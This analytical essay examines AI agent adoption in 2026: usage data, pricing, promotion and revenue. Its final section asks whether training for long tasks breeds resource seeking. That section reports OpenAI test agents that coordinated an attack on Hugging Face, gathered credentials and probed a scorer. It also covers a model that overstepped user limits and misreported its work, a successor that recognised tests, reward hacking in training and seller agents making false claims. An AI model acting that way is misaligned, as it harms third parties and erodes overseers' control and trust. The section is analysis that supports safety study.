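The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on what people do with Claude, covers much more than programming. It sorts conversations into automation, where the person hands a task over, and augmentation, where the person stays involved. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) gives "translate this into French" as an example of automation and "let's write this report together" as an example of augmentation.

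In January 2026, Anthropic reported that augmentation had grown since its September 2025 report, to just over half of chat conversations, while automation still dominated on the API. Anthropic (2026) then sampled a million conversations each from chat and the API in the second week of February, and found that augmentation had risen slightly again in chat and automation had fallen sharply on the API. Both changes run counter to the expectation that people would hand over more and more work.

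Changes in who was using each product probably explain much of this. Claude Code had grown to a large share of API traffic, and it splits one job into many small requests, each of which the index labels separately. A customer-service program that answers billing questions sends requests with no person involved, while a programmer in a Claude Code session is there to give directions. Suppose 90 per cent of requests from business programs are automated and 50 per cent of those from coding sessions. If coding grows from a fifth of the traffic to three-fifths, automation falls from 82 to 66 per cent, even though every customer works as before. Some of those programmers had moved from chat, so they were handing over more work while the API average fell. Anthropic reports the growth of Claude Code's share and the splitting of jobs, but does not offer this explanation itself.

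In chat, the rise in augmentation came from small increases in people learning something and in people checking their own work. Learning counts as augmentation even when there is no task to hand over, as when someone asks how mortgages work. The same edition found that chat users were granting Claude slightly more autonomy on a separate scale, although a rise in augmentation would suggest less. It also found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely to issue a single instruction and more likely to go back and forth. This finding and the Claude Code result seem opposed but can both be true, because a programmer can send many prompts in a session and still let every command run unapproved.

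The latest edition, from June 2026, scored autonomy from 1 to 5. Anthropic found that Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than conversations in chat and Cowork, its agent for office work. About a third of the gap arose because people produced different things in Claude Code, and the rest because they delegated more of the work when producing the same things. For blog posts and articles, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session took a single prompt.

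Better models don't explain the gap. Claude Code users ran Anthropic's strongest models far more often, but among sessions on the same model, Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model, which gives developers considerable influence over autonomy through design alone. But users choose their product, and someone who wants to write one prompt and leave has a reason to choose Claude Code. A cleaner test would randomly assign the same people to different products.

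### When agents wait for people

Where people use agents most, the agents now produce more than people can read. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reported that the agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person.

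By Amdahl's law, if that waiting stayed the same, an infinitely fast agent would finish these sessions only 1.25 times as quickly. Removing the waiting would make them five times as fast. Some of the waiting does little harm, since employees can do other work while an agent sits idle over lunch, and they can run several agents at once. But the possible speedup creates the pressure that the competition view describes, which is strongest in a company whose rivals are also using agents to build their next models.

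Anthropic's employees have responded partly by working on supervision. Between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, the share of interactive sessions they spent setting up, directing and monitoring agents rose from 10 to 22 per cent. They build tools that show what the agents are doing, so one person can follow more of them. By this account, the company was putting more work into checking its agents. If competition alone determined how much autonomy agents get, a company this dependent on them would be among the first to stop checking.

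## How much of the shift would remain without the developers' push

Anthropic's employees use agents without paying for them. Developers have to persuade everyone else to use them, and they have tried free access, low prices, new defaults, training sessions and advertising. Many of these measures began on a known date, so we can look at how use changed afterward. How much of the shift would remain without the push depends on how the push is defined. It can mean only price, promotion and default settings, or it can also include the decision to train models for long tasks, without which developers would have had little to promote.

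### Opening Codex to free accounts

OpenAI released a desktop app for Codex at the start of February 2026. Until then, only ChatGPT's more expensive plans had included Codex. Lee (2026) reported that when the app came out, OpenAI temporarily opened Codex to free accounts and cheaper plans and doubled the usage limits of existing paying users. Within days OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and advertised Codex at the Super Bowl the same week.

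TechRadar's *OpenAI hails 1 million Codex downloads but warns limits may be coming* reported more than a million Codex downloads in little over a week, and a 60 per cent rise in users in the week after the new model. By early March Codex had 1.6 million weekly users, a number that OpenAI said had more than tripled with the new model (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million*). But the app, the free access, the higher limits and the advertisement all arrived at about the same time, so the increase can't be divided among them.

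Codex was also growing before any of this happened. OpenAI said when it released the macOS app that use had already doubled and that more than a million developers had used Codex in the previous month, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches New Codex App For macOS Users* (2026).

OpenAI's figures suggest that the launch month accounted for between a third and a half of Codex's growth over the four months to June, measured in doublings. If users tripled to reach 1.6 million, Codex had roughly 530,000 weekly users before the launch. In June OpenAI reported more than 5 million, up more than sixfold since the app's release, which implies a starting point nearer 830,000. Weekly users therefore grew two- to threefold in February, then roughly tripled by June. The later growth came after the burst of publicity, though Altman, pleased with the response, kept Codex available to free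 accounts after the promotion, possibly with tighter limits.

Customers on business and enterprise plans already had Codex, so its opening to free accounts did not change their access, but their use still grew. Between February and June, weekly enterprise users grew fivefold in engineering, 26-fold in marketing and 41-fold in both sales and recruiting, according to OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026). Even the growth in engineering was close to the sixfold growth of Codex as a whole, so free accounts can't have been necessary for rapid growth. The comparison is imperfect because enterprise customers also got the new app and models, and an employee who tried Codex free at home may have asked for it at work.

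The volume of work supports the same conclusion. Kahn reports that the number of tokens Codex processed each week grew fivefold while its users tripled, so the average user processed about two-thirds more. Newcomers on free accounts would normally lower the average. If they used as much as the average user had before the launch, existing users must have tripled their use. Doubled limits may explain some of that increase, and a model that could finish longer jobs may explain more.

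OpenAI also got bad publicity that spring for reasons unrelated to agents. On 28 February it announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. Some consumers boycotted ChatGPT, and Claude overtook it as the most popular free app in Apple's App Store. Kahn could not tell whether any programmers left Codex over the deal. Weekly use of Codex tripled over the next three months, so if some did leave, many more arrived.

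A later model release better isolates the effect of capability. Kantrowitz wrote on 1 May that GPT-5.5 had doubled Codex's revenue in less than a week. Free accounts bring in no revenue, so generous free access can't explain the jump. But new models also attract publicity, and some customers may have paid only to experiment for a week.

### The campaign inside OpenAI

OpenAI's own staff had no usage limits, so they faced a price of zero throughout. That makes the spring of 2026 a test of promotion with price held fixed. Johnston and colleagues note that the company was running training sessions and regular feedback loops when Codex's share of tokens among legal and recruiting staff jumped from about 20 to about 75 per cent in a month.

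Part of the jump is what steady growth would produce without a campaign, because a steadily growing share rises fastest in the middle of its course. A share of 20 per cent means one Codex token for every four from ChatGPT, and 75 per cent means three for every one, so the ratio grew 12-fold in a month. Johnston and colleagues say only that the January share was "close to zero". If it was 1 per cent, the ratio had already been growing almost threefold a month, and at that pace the share would have reached about 42 per cent by early May. If it was 0.1 per cent, the earlier pace would have taken it to about 61 per cent.

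| Share in January (assumed) | Monthly growth of the ratio, January to April | Share by early May at that pace | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9 times | 42% | about 75% |
| 0.1% | 6.3 times | 61% | about 75% |

So on these assumptions, something sped up adoption in April, adding 14 to 33 percentage points. It may not have been the campaign, which had been under way for some time and was probably already helping the earlier growth. GPT-5.5 also came out that spring.

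Lawyers at OpenAI's customers had the same models as OpenAI's staff, but in June the average one still produced only 1.9 per cent of their tokens with Codex, while almost every department at OpenAI had passed 90 per cent. The campaign doesn't explain the whole gap, because OpenAI's lawyers also sat near people who could help them and paid nothing for a failed attempt.

Because nobody pays for the tokens, Codex's share of them is also a poor guide to how much chat it displaced. The median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. If nine-tenths of those came from Codex, ChatGPT still produced about 1.3 times as many as in November. The calculation is rough because it combines a median with an average, but it leaves open the possibility that legal staff chatted as much as before and added agent work.

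OpenAI conceded to customers in *From assistance to execution* that access alone may not be enough to get agents used, and that companies also need training, shared workflows and data that agents can reach. At the tenth of firms with the heaviest use, 21 per cent of weekly users had used plugins (add-ons that connect an agent to company tools), compared with 9 per cent at typical firms. Much of the push in offices therefore has to come from employers, who will make the effort only if they expect to benefit.

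### What customers have paid

Revenue is a stricter test than downloads. Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026, contains the fullest public accounts of a company whose growth depended on agents. Its revenue rose from $376 million in the first quarter of 2025, when Claude Code appeared, to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026).

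Anthropic's accounts also limit how much of that growth investors' money could explain. Financial Express gives revenue of $1.16 billion and an operating loss of $2.14 billion for the first half of 2025, so customers covered 35 per cent of costs of about $3.3 billion. In the first half of 2026 revenue was $16.29 billion and the operating loss was $693 million, so customers covered about 96 per cent of costs. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter. Investors' money was essential when Claude Code was new, but by 2026 customers were covering nearly all of the company's costs, including the development of future models. Some customers could still have been getting far more than they paid for while others made up the difference.

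It is harder to say how much of the revenue came from agents. Longport's *Demand Surges, Computing Power Strained!*, citing The Information, reported that Claude Code's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $2.5 billion in two months. Longport dates the rise to the winter of 2024–25, which must be a year too early, because Claude Code did not go on sale until February 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a conference in early March 2026 that total annualised revenue was $19 billion, up $6 billion in February alone. These figures put Claude Code at between 13 and 19 per cent of the total. Agents' share was at least that large, because other companies also pay Anthropic to run their own agents on Claude. Its upper limit is unknown, because some business programs that call Claude only sort messages or answer a question.

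The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention rate is about 900 per cent, meaning that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spend $900, even after counting those who cut back or left. This is the best evidence so far that business customers kept using Claude after the novelty wore off. But the rate could be this high even if most customers had left. If ten customers each spent $10, nine cancelled and the tenth raised its spending to $900, retention would also be 900 per cent. This matters for Anthropic because five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

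Some of the revenue is weak evidence of ordinary demand. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including other AI companies that trained models on Claude's answers. Early in 2026 there was also a craze for "tokenmaxxing", in which people tried to use as many tokens as they could. Tokens that an engineer uses to look productive add to revenue just as tokens used to fix a bug do.

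Anthropic's spending on sales, marketing and distribution meanwhile rose 27-fold, from about $116 million in the first half of 2025 to about $3.1 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue grew 14-fold, so the share spent this way rose from 10 to 19 per cent. Some of the increase may be a result of higher sales rather than a push by the company. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue now comes through the cloud businesses of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, and the spending total includes payments to such partners. If those payments are commissions, they rise because sales rise.

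People spent little on AI outside programming. Claude Enterprise users who don't code cost their employers an average of under $75 a month (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). A company would need at least 112 such users to spend $100,000 in a year. More than 11,900 customers spent that much in the year to September 2026, and coding is the most likely reason most of them did.

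### Flat fees and metered prices

A flat subscription encourages people to try an agent, because each additional task is free until they reach a limit. Suppose ten people pay $20 a month. Nine of them ask questions that cost the company $10 each to answer, and the tenth runs an agent all day at a cost of $150. The company takes in $200 and spends $240. Without the tenth customer, it would take in $180 and spend $90. Longport quotes Sudip Roy, co-founder of the software company Adaption Labs, as saying subscriptions are "essentially priced for 'under-utilization'". An agent can keep working while its owner sleeps, so it can use up the allowance that these prices assume will go unused.

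Subscriptions are a small part of Anthropic's revenue. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) reports that 83 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from consumption, which leaves at most 17 per cent for flat plans. But subscribers' share of *use* could be much larger. If a dollar of subscription buys $k$ times as much use as a metered dollar, the subscribers' share of use is

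$$\frac{0.17\,k}{0.17\,k + 0.83}$$

At $k = 1$ this is 17 per cent, and at $k = 5$ it is about half. Anthropic has not published $k$. Some subscribers would pay full price if they had to, so these figures are upper limits on the use that would disappear without subsidised plans.

Anthropic has already moved some customers to metered prices. Longport reported that Claude Enterprise was switching to usage-based billing as a direct result of Claude Code's explosive growth. Anthropic's revenue kept growing, which suggests that low prices had not been holding up demand. Quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion at the start of 2026 to $11.6 billion by the spring and $16.8 billion over the summer, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). But revenue is an imperfect test, because metering can raise it while use falls. If a customer halves her use but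 pays three times as much for each task, the revenue from her rises by half.

By the summer there were signs that customers were resisting the cost. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an interviewer recalled corporations complaining about the cost after the pricing change. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* said that some organisations had already pulled back because of consumption costs, but Forrester is a consultancy that advises such companies, and it named none. Hindustan Times reported that companies of all kinds were watching their AI spending more closely and limiting what engineers could use. The analyst Henry Blodget calculated that Anthropic's monthly revenue growth fell from 88 per cent in February to 4 per cent in September.

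Growth of 4 per cent a month is still 60 per cent a year, and the slowdown has several possible causes. Understanding AI suggests that demand for Claude Code may be nearing saturation. Mowshowitz blames a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's, and mentions claims that customers use less in the third quarter. Hindustan Times adds that Meta and Microsoft, which had spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's technology, were pushing staff towards in-house tools. Daily use of Codex had risen tenfold since early August. Many customers seem to have switched agents, which does not suggest that they wanted to go back to chat.

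Falling prices will provide another test. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, completes tasks for 40 per cent less than its predecessor. Customers billed by use would have to run about 1.67 times as many tasks ($1/0.6$) for Anthropic to earn the same amount. If they run fewer, unmet demand was smaller than the company assumes in its spending plans.

Consumers have been much less willing to pay than businesses. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that only 4.5 per cent of American consumers had a paid personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in August 2026, according to Asianet Newsable. The top tenth of spenders accounted for about half of the spending and spent disproportionately on coding, productivity and creative tools. A panel of email receipts showed Claude's American subscribers cancelling at a rising rate. The receipts don't show whether these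 subscribers gave up on agents or moved to ChatGPT, which regained momentum after OpenAI launched new models and ChatGPT Work in July.

### Advertising Muse

Meta's personal agent, Muse, shows how many people advertising can bring in. It reached 5 million American downloads in 22 days, compared with 56 days for ChatGPT and 492 for Claude, according to estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower reported in IT之家's *仅用 22 天：Meta Muse 超越 ChatGPT，成美国下载量破 500 万次最快 AI 应用*. Sensor Tower counted only 23 apps that had passed 5 million American downloads so quickly. All but three were games, and one of those three was Threads, also from Meta.

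Meta increased its advertising for Muse on 16 September, and downloads rose 73 per cent that day. If downloads would otherwise have stayed level, the additional advertisements brought in 73 of every 173, or 42 per cent. That estimate covers only one day. It may be too low, because it leaves out people who came because of earlier advertisements, or because later ones had kept Muse at the top of the App Store chart. It may also be too high, because it counts people who would have downloaded Muse that day anyway, perhaps after a friend mentioned it.

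Over the following two weeks, Muse took up as much as half of the advertising space Meta gave its own products, leaving less for Facebook and WhatsApp. A smaller company would have to buy that space. Muse also has a free version, so a download measures curiosity. Claude was the slowest of these apps to reach 5 million downloads, yet Anthropic's agents earn billions of dollars, which suggests that early downloads poorly predict whether people will pay for an agent's work.

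ChatGPT was the best-known AI product in the world throughout the year to February 2026, but OpenAI lost its lead among business customers. Kahn cites figures from Ramp, which manages companies' expenses, showing that OpenAI's share of business AI chatbot invoices fell over that year from almost 90 per cent to about 35 per cent, while Anthropic's rose from just over 10 per cent to more than 60 per cent. Ramp's customers may not be typical, but these invoices are for actual spending.

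### What the buyers got for it

If agents produce something valuable, buyers have a reason to keep paying after the promotion stops. Counting the agents' activity overstates that value. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September. In Johnston and colleagues' summary, this is because people still have to do the later stages of the work, and those stages delay everything else.

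Amdahl's law gives almost the same number. If writing and debugging code is about a third of a software engineer's work, as Narayanan estimated, and goes 2.8 times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3 \times 2.8}} \approx 1.27$$

or 27 per cent. The close match is partly luck, since 180 per cent was the largest effect and more activity is not the same as faster work. But it shows that a large gain in coding and a modest gain in releases are compatible, with no need to suppose that the agents' code is worthless.

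A 30 per cent rise in releases would still be worth a great deal to most software companies if customers wanted the releases. The flat downloads are a bigger problem for the demand view. They suggest that some of the additional software had few users, in which case employers have been paying for output that earns them little. Employers may not have noticed this yet, and the limits on engineers' spending could be a sign that they are starting to.

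When a company tells its programmers to use an agent, how much they use it reflects the order, so only their output can show whether the agent was worth having. The success of companies that adopt AI does not settle the question either. OpenAI found that American public companies using its enterprise product had more assets, more employees and higher research spending than those that didn't, but large, rich companies may just be quicker to buy new software.

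Experiments avoid this problem by giving the tool to some workers and not others. In one described by Johnston and colleagues, Dillon and colleagues (2025) studied workers with access to an AI tool built into their email, meetings and writing software. The workers saved time, especially on email, but there was little evidence that they took on more or different tasks. That tool was an assistant, and an agent might change people's work more. Still, the result suggests that people can like a tool and save time with it while their employer sees almost no difference.

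### Dividing the credit

It is tempting to ask what percentage of the shift came from demand, from push and from better models. The question has no single answer, because each of them makes the others more effective. Here is a hypothetical example, with the number of programmers out of 100 who use an agent:

| | No promotion | Promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 5 | 10 |
| Newer model | 30 | 60 |

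Use rises by 55 in total. If the promotion comes first, it adds 5 users and the newer model adds 50, so promotion gets 9 per cent of the credit. If the model comes first, it adds 25 and promotion adds 30, so promotion gets 55 per cent. Both calculations are correct. Taking promotion away at the end would remove half the users, and taking the newer model away instead would remove five-sixths, so the two shares add up to more than 100 per cent. All four numbers in the table also depend on demand, and would be close to zero if programmers had no bugs to fix.

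Each cell has a rough historical example. AutoGPT drew enormous attention in 2023 but had a weak model, and people soon stopped using it. OpenClaw had strong models and almost no promotion at first, and it spread quickly among enthusiasts. Codex in 2026 had both strong models and promotion. Projects like *nlsh* had weak models and no promotion, and hardly anyone noticed them.

If the push is defined narrowly, as subsidised prices, advertising and defaults, probably between half and nearly all of the shift in paid coding work would remain without it. The upper end is believable because most of Anthropic's revenue is metered and customers cover almost all of its costs. The lower end assumes, pessimistically, that subscribers do half the work on Claude and would leave if they had to pay for it in full. The craze for using tokens could push the true figure lower still, but revenue kept growing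 after spending limits came in during the summer.

For consumer agents, the range is wider and lower. If the rough estimate for 16 September is right, about 58 per cent of Muse's downloads that day would have happened without the extra advertisements, and probably fewer with no advertising at all. How many of those people still use Muse is unknown. For office work, the evidence supports almost any figure from 1.9 per cent, the share of their tokens that customers' lawyers produced with Codex, to the 90 per cent or more at OpenAI, depending on how much help and encouragement an employer provides.

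Very little of the shift would remain without the developers' push, in the broad sense of the word. If developers had not trained models for long tasks, agents in 2026 would look much like AutoGPT. Demand still mattered, because developers also trained those models expecting people to pay for the results.

Promotion can also change when people adopt a product without changing how many eventually do. Through the first half of 2026, the ratio of Codex users to ChatGPT users doubled about every two and a half months. At that rate, tripling the number of users equals about four months of ordinary growth. If the February launch only attracted people who would have come later anyway, its effect would have disappeared from the figures by the summer. If it also reached people who would otherwise never have tried an agent, some of the effect would be permanent. OpenAI's published totals are consistent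 with either possibility.

A randomised trial could separate most of the effect of the developers' push from users' own demand for agents. Researchers would offer one model in two forms, as a chat assistant and as an agent, each priced at its full running cost. They would assign whole companies to each group, since colleagues teach each other. Each participant would get a monthly sum in cash and keep whatever they didn't spend, so using the agent would cost them money. Half of each group would also get the promotion, with training sessions and the product switched on by default. After six months, the researchers would count how many participants were still paying, and judges would assess the finished work without knowing which product had produced it.

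Such a trial would need to be large. A simple comparison needs about 350 people in each of two groups to detect a rise from 30 to 40 per cent in the share still paying (with the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power). Detecting whether promotion raises the agent's advantage over chat by the same 10 points takes about 700 people in each of four groups, or 2,800 in all, which OpenAI or Anthropic could recruit in a day. Assigning whole companies instead of individuals would require more people.

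Neither company has an obvious reason to run the trial, because a poor result would embarrass the product and a good one would only confirm what its salespeople already say. The trial would also leave out the decision that mattered most, which was what to train the models for. To measure the effect of that decision, a developer would have to train two models with the same computing budget, one for long tasks and one for conversation, and see which one customers would rather pay for.

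## Whether selection for useful agents also selects for resource seeking

Training a model for long tasks may give it more than the ability to finish them. Some people who worry about advanced AI expect such training to produce resource seeking, a tendency to acquire access, computing power, money or influence beyond what a task calls for. Customers who only wanted a bug fixed would then be paying for that tendency without knowing it. The argument has five steps:

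1. Buyers reward products that finish tasks.
2. To win those buyers, developers train models on long tasks.
3. That training makes models persistent, so they keep looking for ways around obstacles.
4. The persistence extends beyond the task, to things the user did not ask for or allow.
5. Systems that acquire more access or computing power spread further than systems that don't.

Each step could be true even if the next is false. There is good evidence that buyers pay for finished work and that developers train for it. The incidents of 2026 support the claim that training produces persistence, and give some support to the claim that persistence goes too far. The only evidence that acquisitive systems spread further comes from simulations, and there is little of it.

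### Tokens the customer chose to spend

Agents use far more computing than chat assistants, but heavy use is not in itself resource seeking. If a programmer has five agents rewrite an old program overnight for $300, she chose to spend the money, the job called for it, and the agents keep nothing afterwards. The same is true of the OpenAI employees whose agents did 71 hours of work in a day, and of the people who burned tokens during the "tokenmaxxing" craze, however wasteful that was. An AutoGPT agent stuck in a loop cost its owner money she hadn't meant to spend, but it acquired nothing.

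Resource seeking can take few tokens by comparison. If the agent repairing the sales tax came across the password to the shop's live site and saved it in case it proved useful, that might take a few dozen. Token counts would not reveal this, so Codex's growing share of OpenAI's output is not evidence either way. Better evidence would be whether the agent acquired something that its task didn't call for and its user hadn't allowed.

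Companies that charge by the token have a reason to prefer agents that use a lot of them. That motive is the company's rather than the agent's, and customers who pay by the token have a reason to prefer agents that use fewer.

### Why long tasks might produce persistence

Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argued that success at long tasks and persistence are almost the same property. Long tasks in the real world keep running into problems nobody planned for. A system that switched to a new aim at each setback would rarely finish, so a system that does finish must keep returning to its target. Soares calls this "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, and makes no claim about what happens inside the system. In this sense, we might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged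 itself in.

He also claimed that the target need not be the one the developers trained for, though he admitted giving even less argument for this. Evolution favoured humans who left descendants, but humans ended up wanting good meals and admiring friends, and they later invented birth control. A persistent AI could likewise pursue something that only correlated with success in training. It might then treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

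A reviewer of the post thought the link between long tasks and persistence was obvious, but listed ways the danger might not follow. A system could also have a disposition to act with integrity, strong enough to override its persistence when the two conflict. Developers might build its persistence so that it doesn't extend to turning on its users. People could decline to build fully autonomous systems, for example by keeping a person in the loop, though the reviewer acknowledged the economic pressure against that.

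Persistence can also come from the software around the model, which prompts it for another action until the task is done. AutoGPT had this kind of persistence in 2023 and still completed few tasks. Soares's argument concerns persistence that the model itself has learned, and OpenAI has deliberately trained at least one model for that. CyberScoop quotes the company's technical report on an internal research model that was "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work". Training can therefore produce persistence, at least when the developer aims for it.

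### The attack on Hugging Face

That research model drove most of an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software weaknesses, and had intended the agents to work separately. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. They took control of some of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems.

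METR concluded that the agents were trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. Many had received tasks that were impossible as set. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had:

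$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

The faulty test clearly contributed. OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and the agents rarely gave up even when a task appeared impossible.

But the test can't be the whole explanation, because agents first left messages for one another in May, during training. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model, it found that attempts to get around the rules of the task had been reinforced and had become more common as the run went on. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* summarised this as training that sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. OpenAI said only that the reinforcement may have contributed to what happened in July. The question is still open, and METR has since called for investigations into whether such misbehaviour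 can be traced to particular training runs, according to The Decoder.

No customer chose the research model, since OpenAI never meant to release it and only a few of its staff used it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, played a smaller part. Customers may have influenced the research model indirectly by making persistence valuable, but OpenAI also wants persistent agents for its own research, so the research model might have been much the same without customer demand.

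The agents mostly overreached to pass the test, which was the goal they had been given. But OpenAI found some that had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. METR found agents that joined experiments for the group's benefit at the risk of failing their own tasks. This comes close to the resource seeking that Soares and others fear, because the agents were gathering things for their general usefulness.

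Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they wrongly inferred that the scorer would also check how they had got it. They kept up the attack for days without improving their scores, so training on that test would not have rewarded the extra effort.

The activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended, which suggests that the persistence lasted about as long as the task. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in a separate test, another internal model found access material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to gain administrator rights. One system can thus build on access that another acquired, even if neither has a goal that outlasts its task.

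METR's account also has limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to review and used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the analysis. They did not check OpenAI's report, which came out the same day as METR's account.

### The release OpenAI cancelled

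Unlike the research model, GPT-6.1 Astra was meant for customers. OpenAI planned to release it in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026 but cancelled in late September after internal tests. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", so it gave up less often when a task became hard. It had also become worse at staying within the limits that users set. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it could carry on with a task without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that was unsafe. It also described what it had done less reliably than its predecessor.

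Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called this a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). If persistence and overreach do rise together in training, customers who pay for the first will tend to get the second. One comparison between two models can't establish that they rise together, and OpenAI had not yet investigated the cause when it cancelled the release. It kept the underlying model for further training, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*, so it presumably expected to remove the overreach without losing everything else.

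OpenAI later released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the successor did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, on most alignment tests, particularly those involving agent work. That suggests OpenAI recovered much of the lost ground. But the successor was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its scores may overstate its alignment.

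GPT-6.1 Astra's overreach probably came from its training, since no report attributes it to the tests and no customer ever used the model. Competition did not force OpenAI to release it, although Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day the cancellation became public. OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, so it lost less by waiting.

The other overreach that OpenAI disclosed that year, including attempts to reach systems belonging to the United Nations and the Australian government, also came from its own internal environments. Developers deliberately make their tests hard and record them closely. A bookkeeper who gives an agent her invoices does neither, so these cases are weak evidence of how often customers' agents overstep.

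### What evolved in the arithmetic market

The market simulation by Pilgrim and colleagues tests more directly whether selection can spread a trait that nobody pays for. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer, and another charged them one unit per output token.

The payment rules show why agents failed so quickly at first. If an agent answers correctly with probability $a$, or uses $T$ tokens per answer, its average gain per round is

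$$100 - 500(1-a) \qquad \text{or} \qquad 100 - T$$

In the market that fined errors, an agent needed to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. The first agents were right 37 per cent of the time, so they lost an average of 215 units a round and at that rate would last about five rounds. In the market that charged for tokens, the first agents used about 309 each and lost money almost as fast. By the last round, agents used 160 on average, still 60 too many to break even. On average, about two agents went bankrupt in this market each round.

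The prompts that survived under the token charge included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, all the agents left at the end descended from one founder. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the payment rules, and the agents received no feedback and had no memory, so none of them could have planned the result. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens used and accuracy was 0.82, which is why charging for text also made the answers worse.

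Overreach could spread in the same way if it goes along with persistence. But the experiment doesn't test for resource seeking, because its agents had no way to acquire resources such as computing power, passwords or more customers. Selection cut their use of tokens, the one resource they did use, by about half, because the market charged for them. Real customers on metered prices also pay for tokens, but they pay nothing extra when an agent holds more access than it needs, at least until something goes wrong.

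The arithmetic market resembles a real one in that companies try different instructions, drop those that do badly and copy those that work. But it also paid for wrong answers, which few customers would do if they checked, though Pilgrim and colleagues note that in some fields people can't check or don't bother. They used a single model and one kind of problem, and they didn't try a market that both fined errors and charged for tokens, which would be closer to what an agent's buyer usually wants. Real developers also redesign their products on purpose, so they could notice a collapse in accuracy and correct it before going bankrupt.

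### Whether overreach wins customers

Acquisitive systems will spread only if acquiring more helps them win users or get copied. The nearest evidence comes from *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), in which agents competed to sell real software tools. *Toolflation* used ten tools that collect data from Amazon and ten that collect it from Instagram, and gave each one a seller agent that could rewrite the tool's short description before each of 19 rounds. Sellers were told only to aim to be selected more often in the next round. The buyer agents, Claude Code and Codex, saw only the descriptions and chose a tool for each of 360 questions. The researchers had run every tool beforehand, so they knew which ones could answer.

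Five models served as sellers across 20 markets, and in every market the descriptions came to claim more than the vendors' originals had. In 16 of them the exaggeration stayed mild and buyers did about as well as before, sometimes better, because longer lists of features helped them choose. The other four used Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as the seller. About half of the claims in those descriptions did not appear in the evidence the sellers had been shown, and the sellers copied one another until the descriptions were nearly alike. Buyers then mostly chose whichever tool was listed first. On Amazon their success rate fell from 89 per cent to about 30, when choosing at random would have given 28.

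Tools that could answer almost no questions won no choices under their vendors' own descriptions, but ended up with between a quarter and two-fifths of choices in those four markets. One was a database of seller contacts that answered none of the questions, and buyers chose it only in rounds when its description presented it as a product scraper. Exaggerating what a tool could do therefore benefited vendors at buyers' expense.

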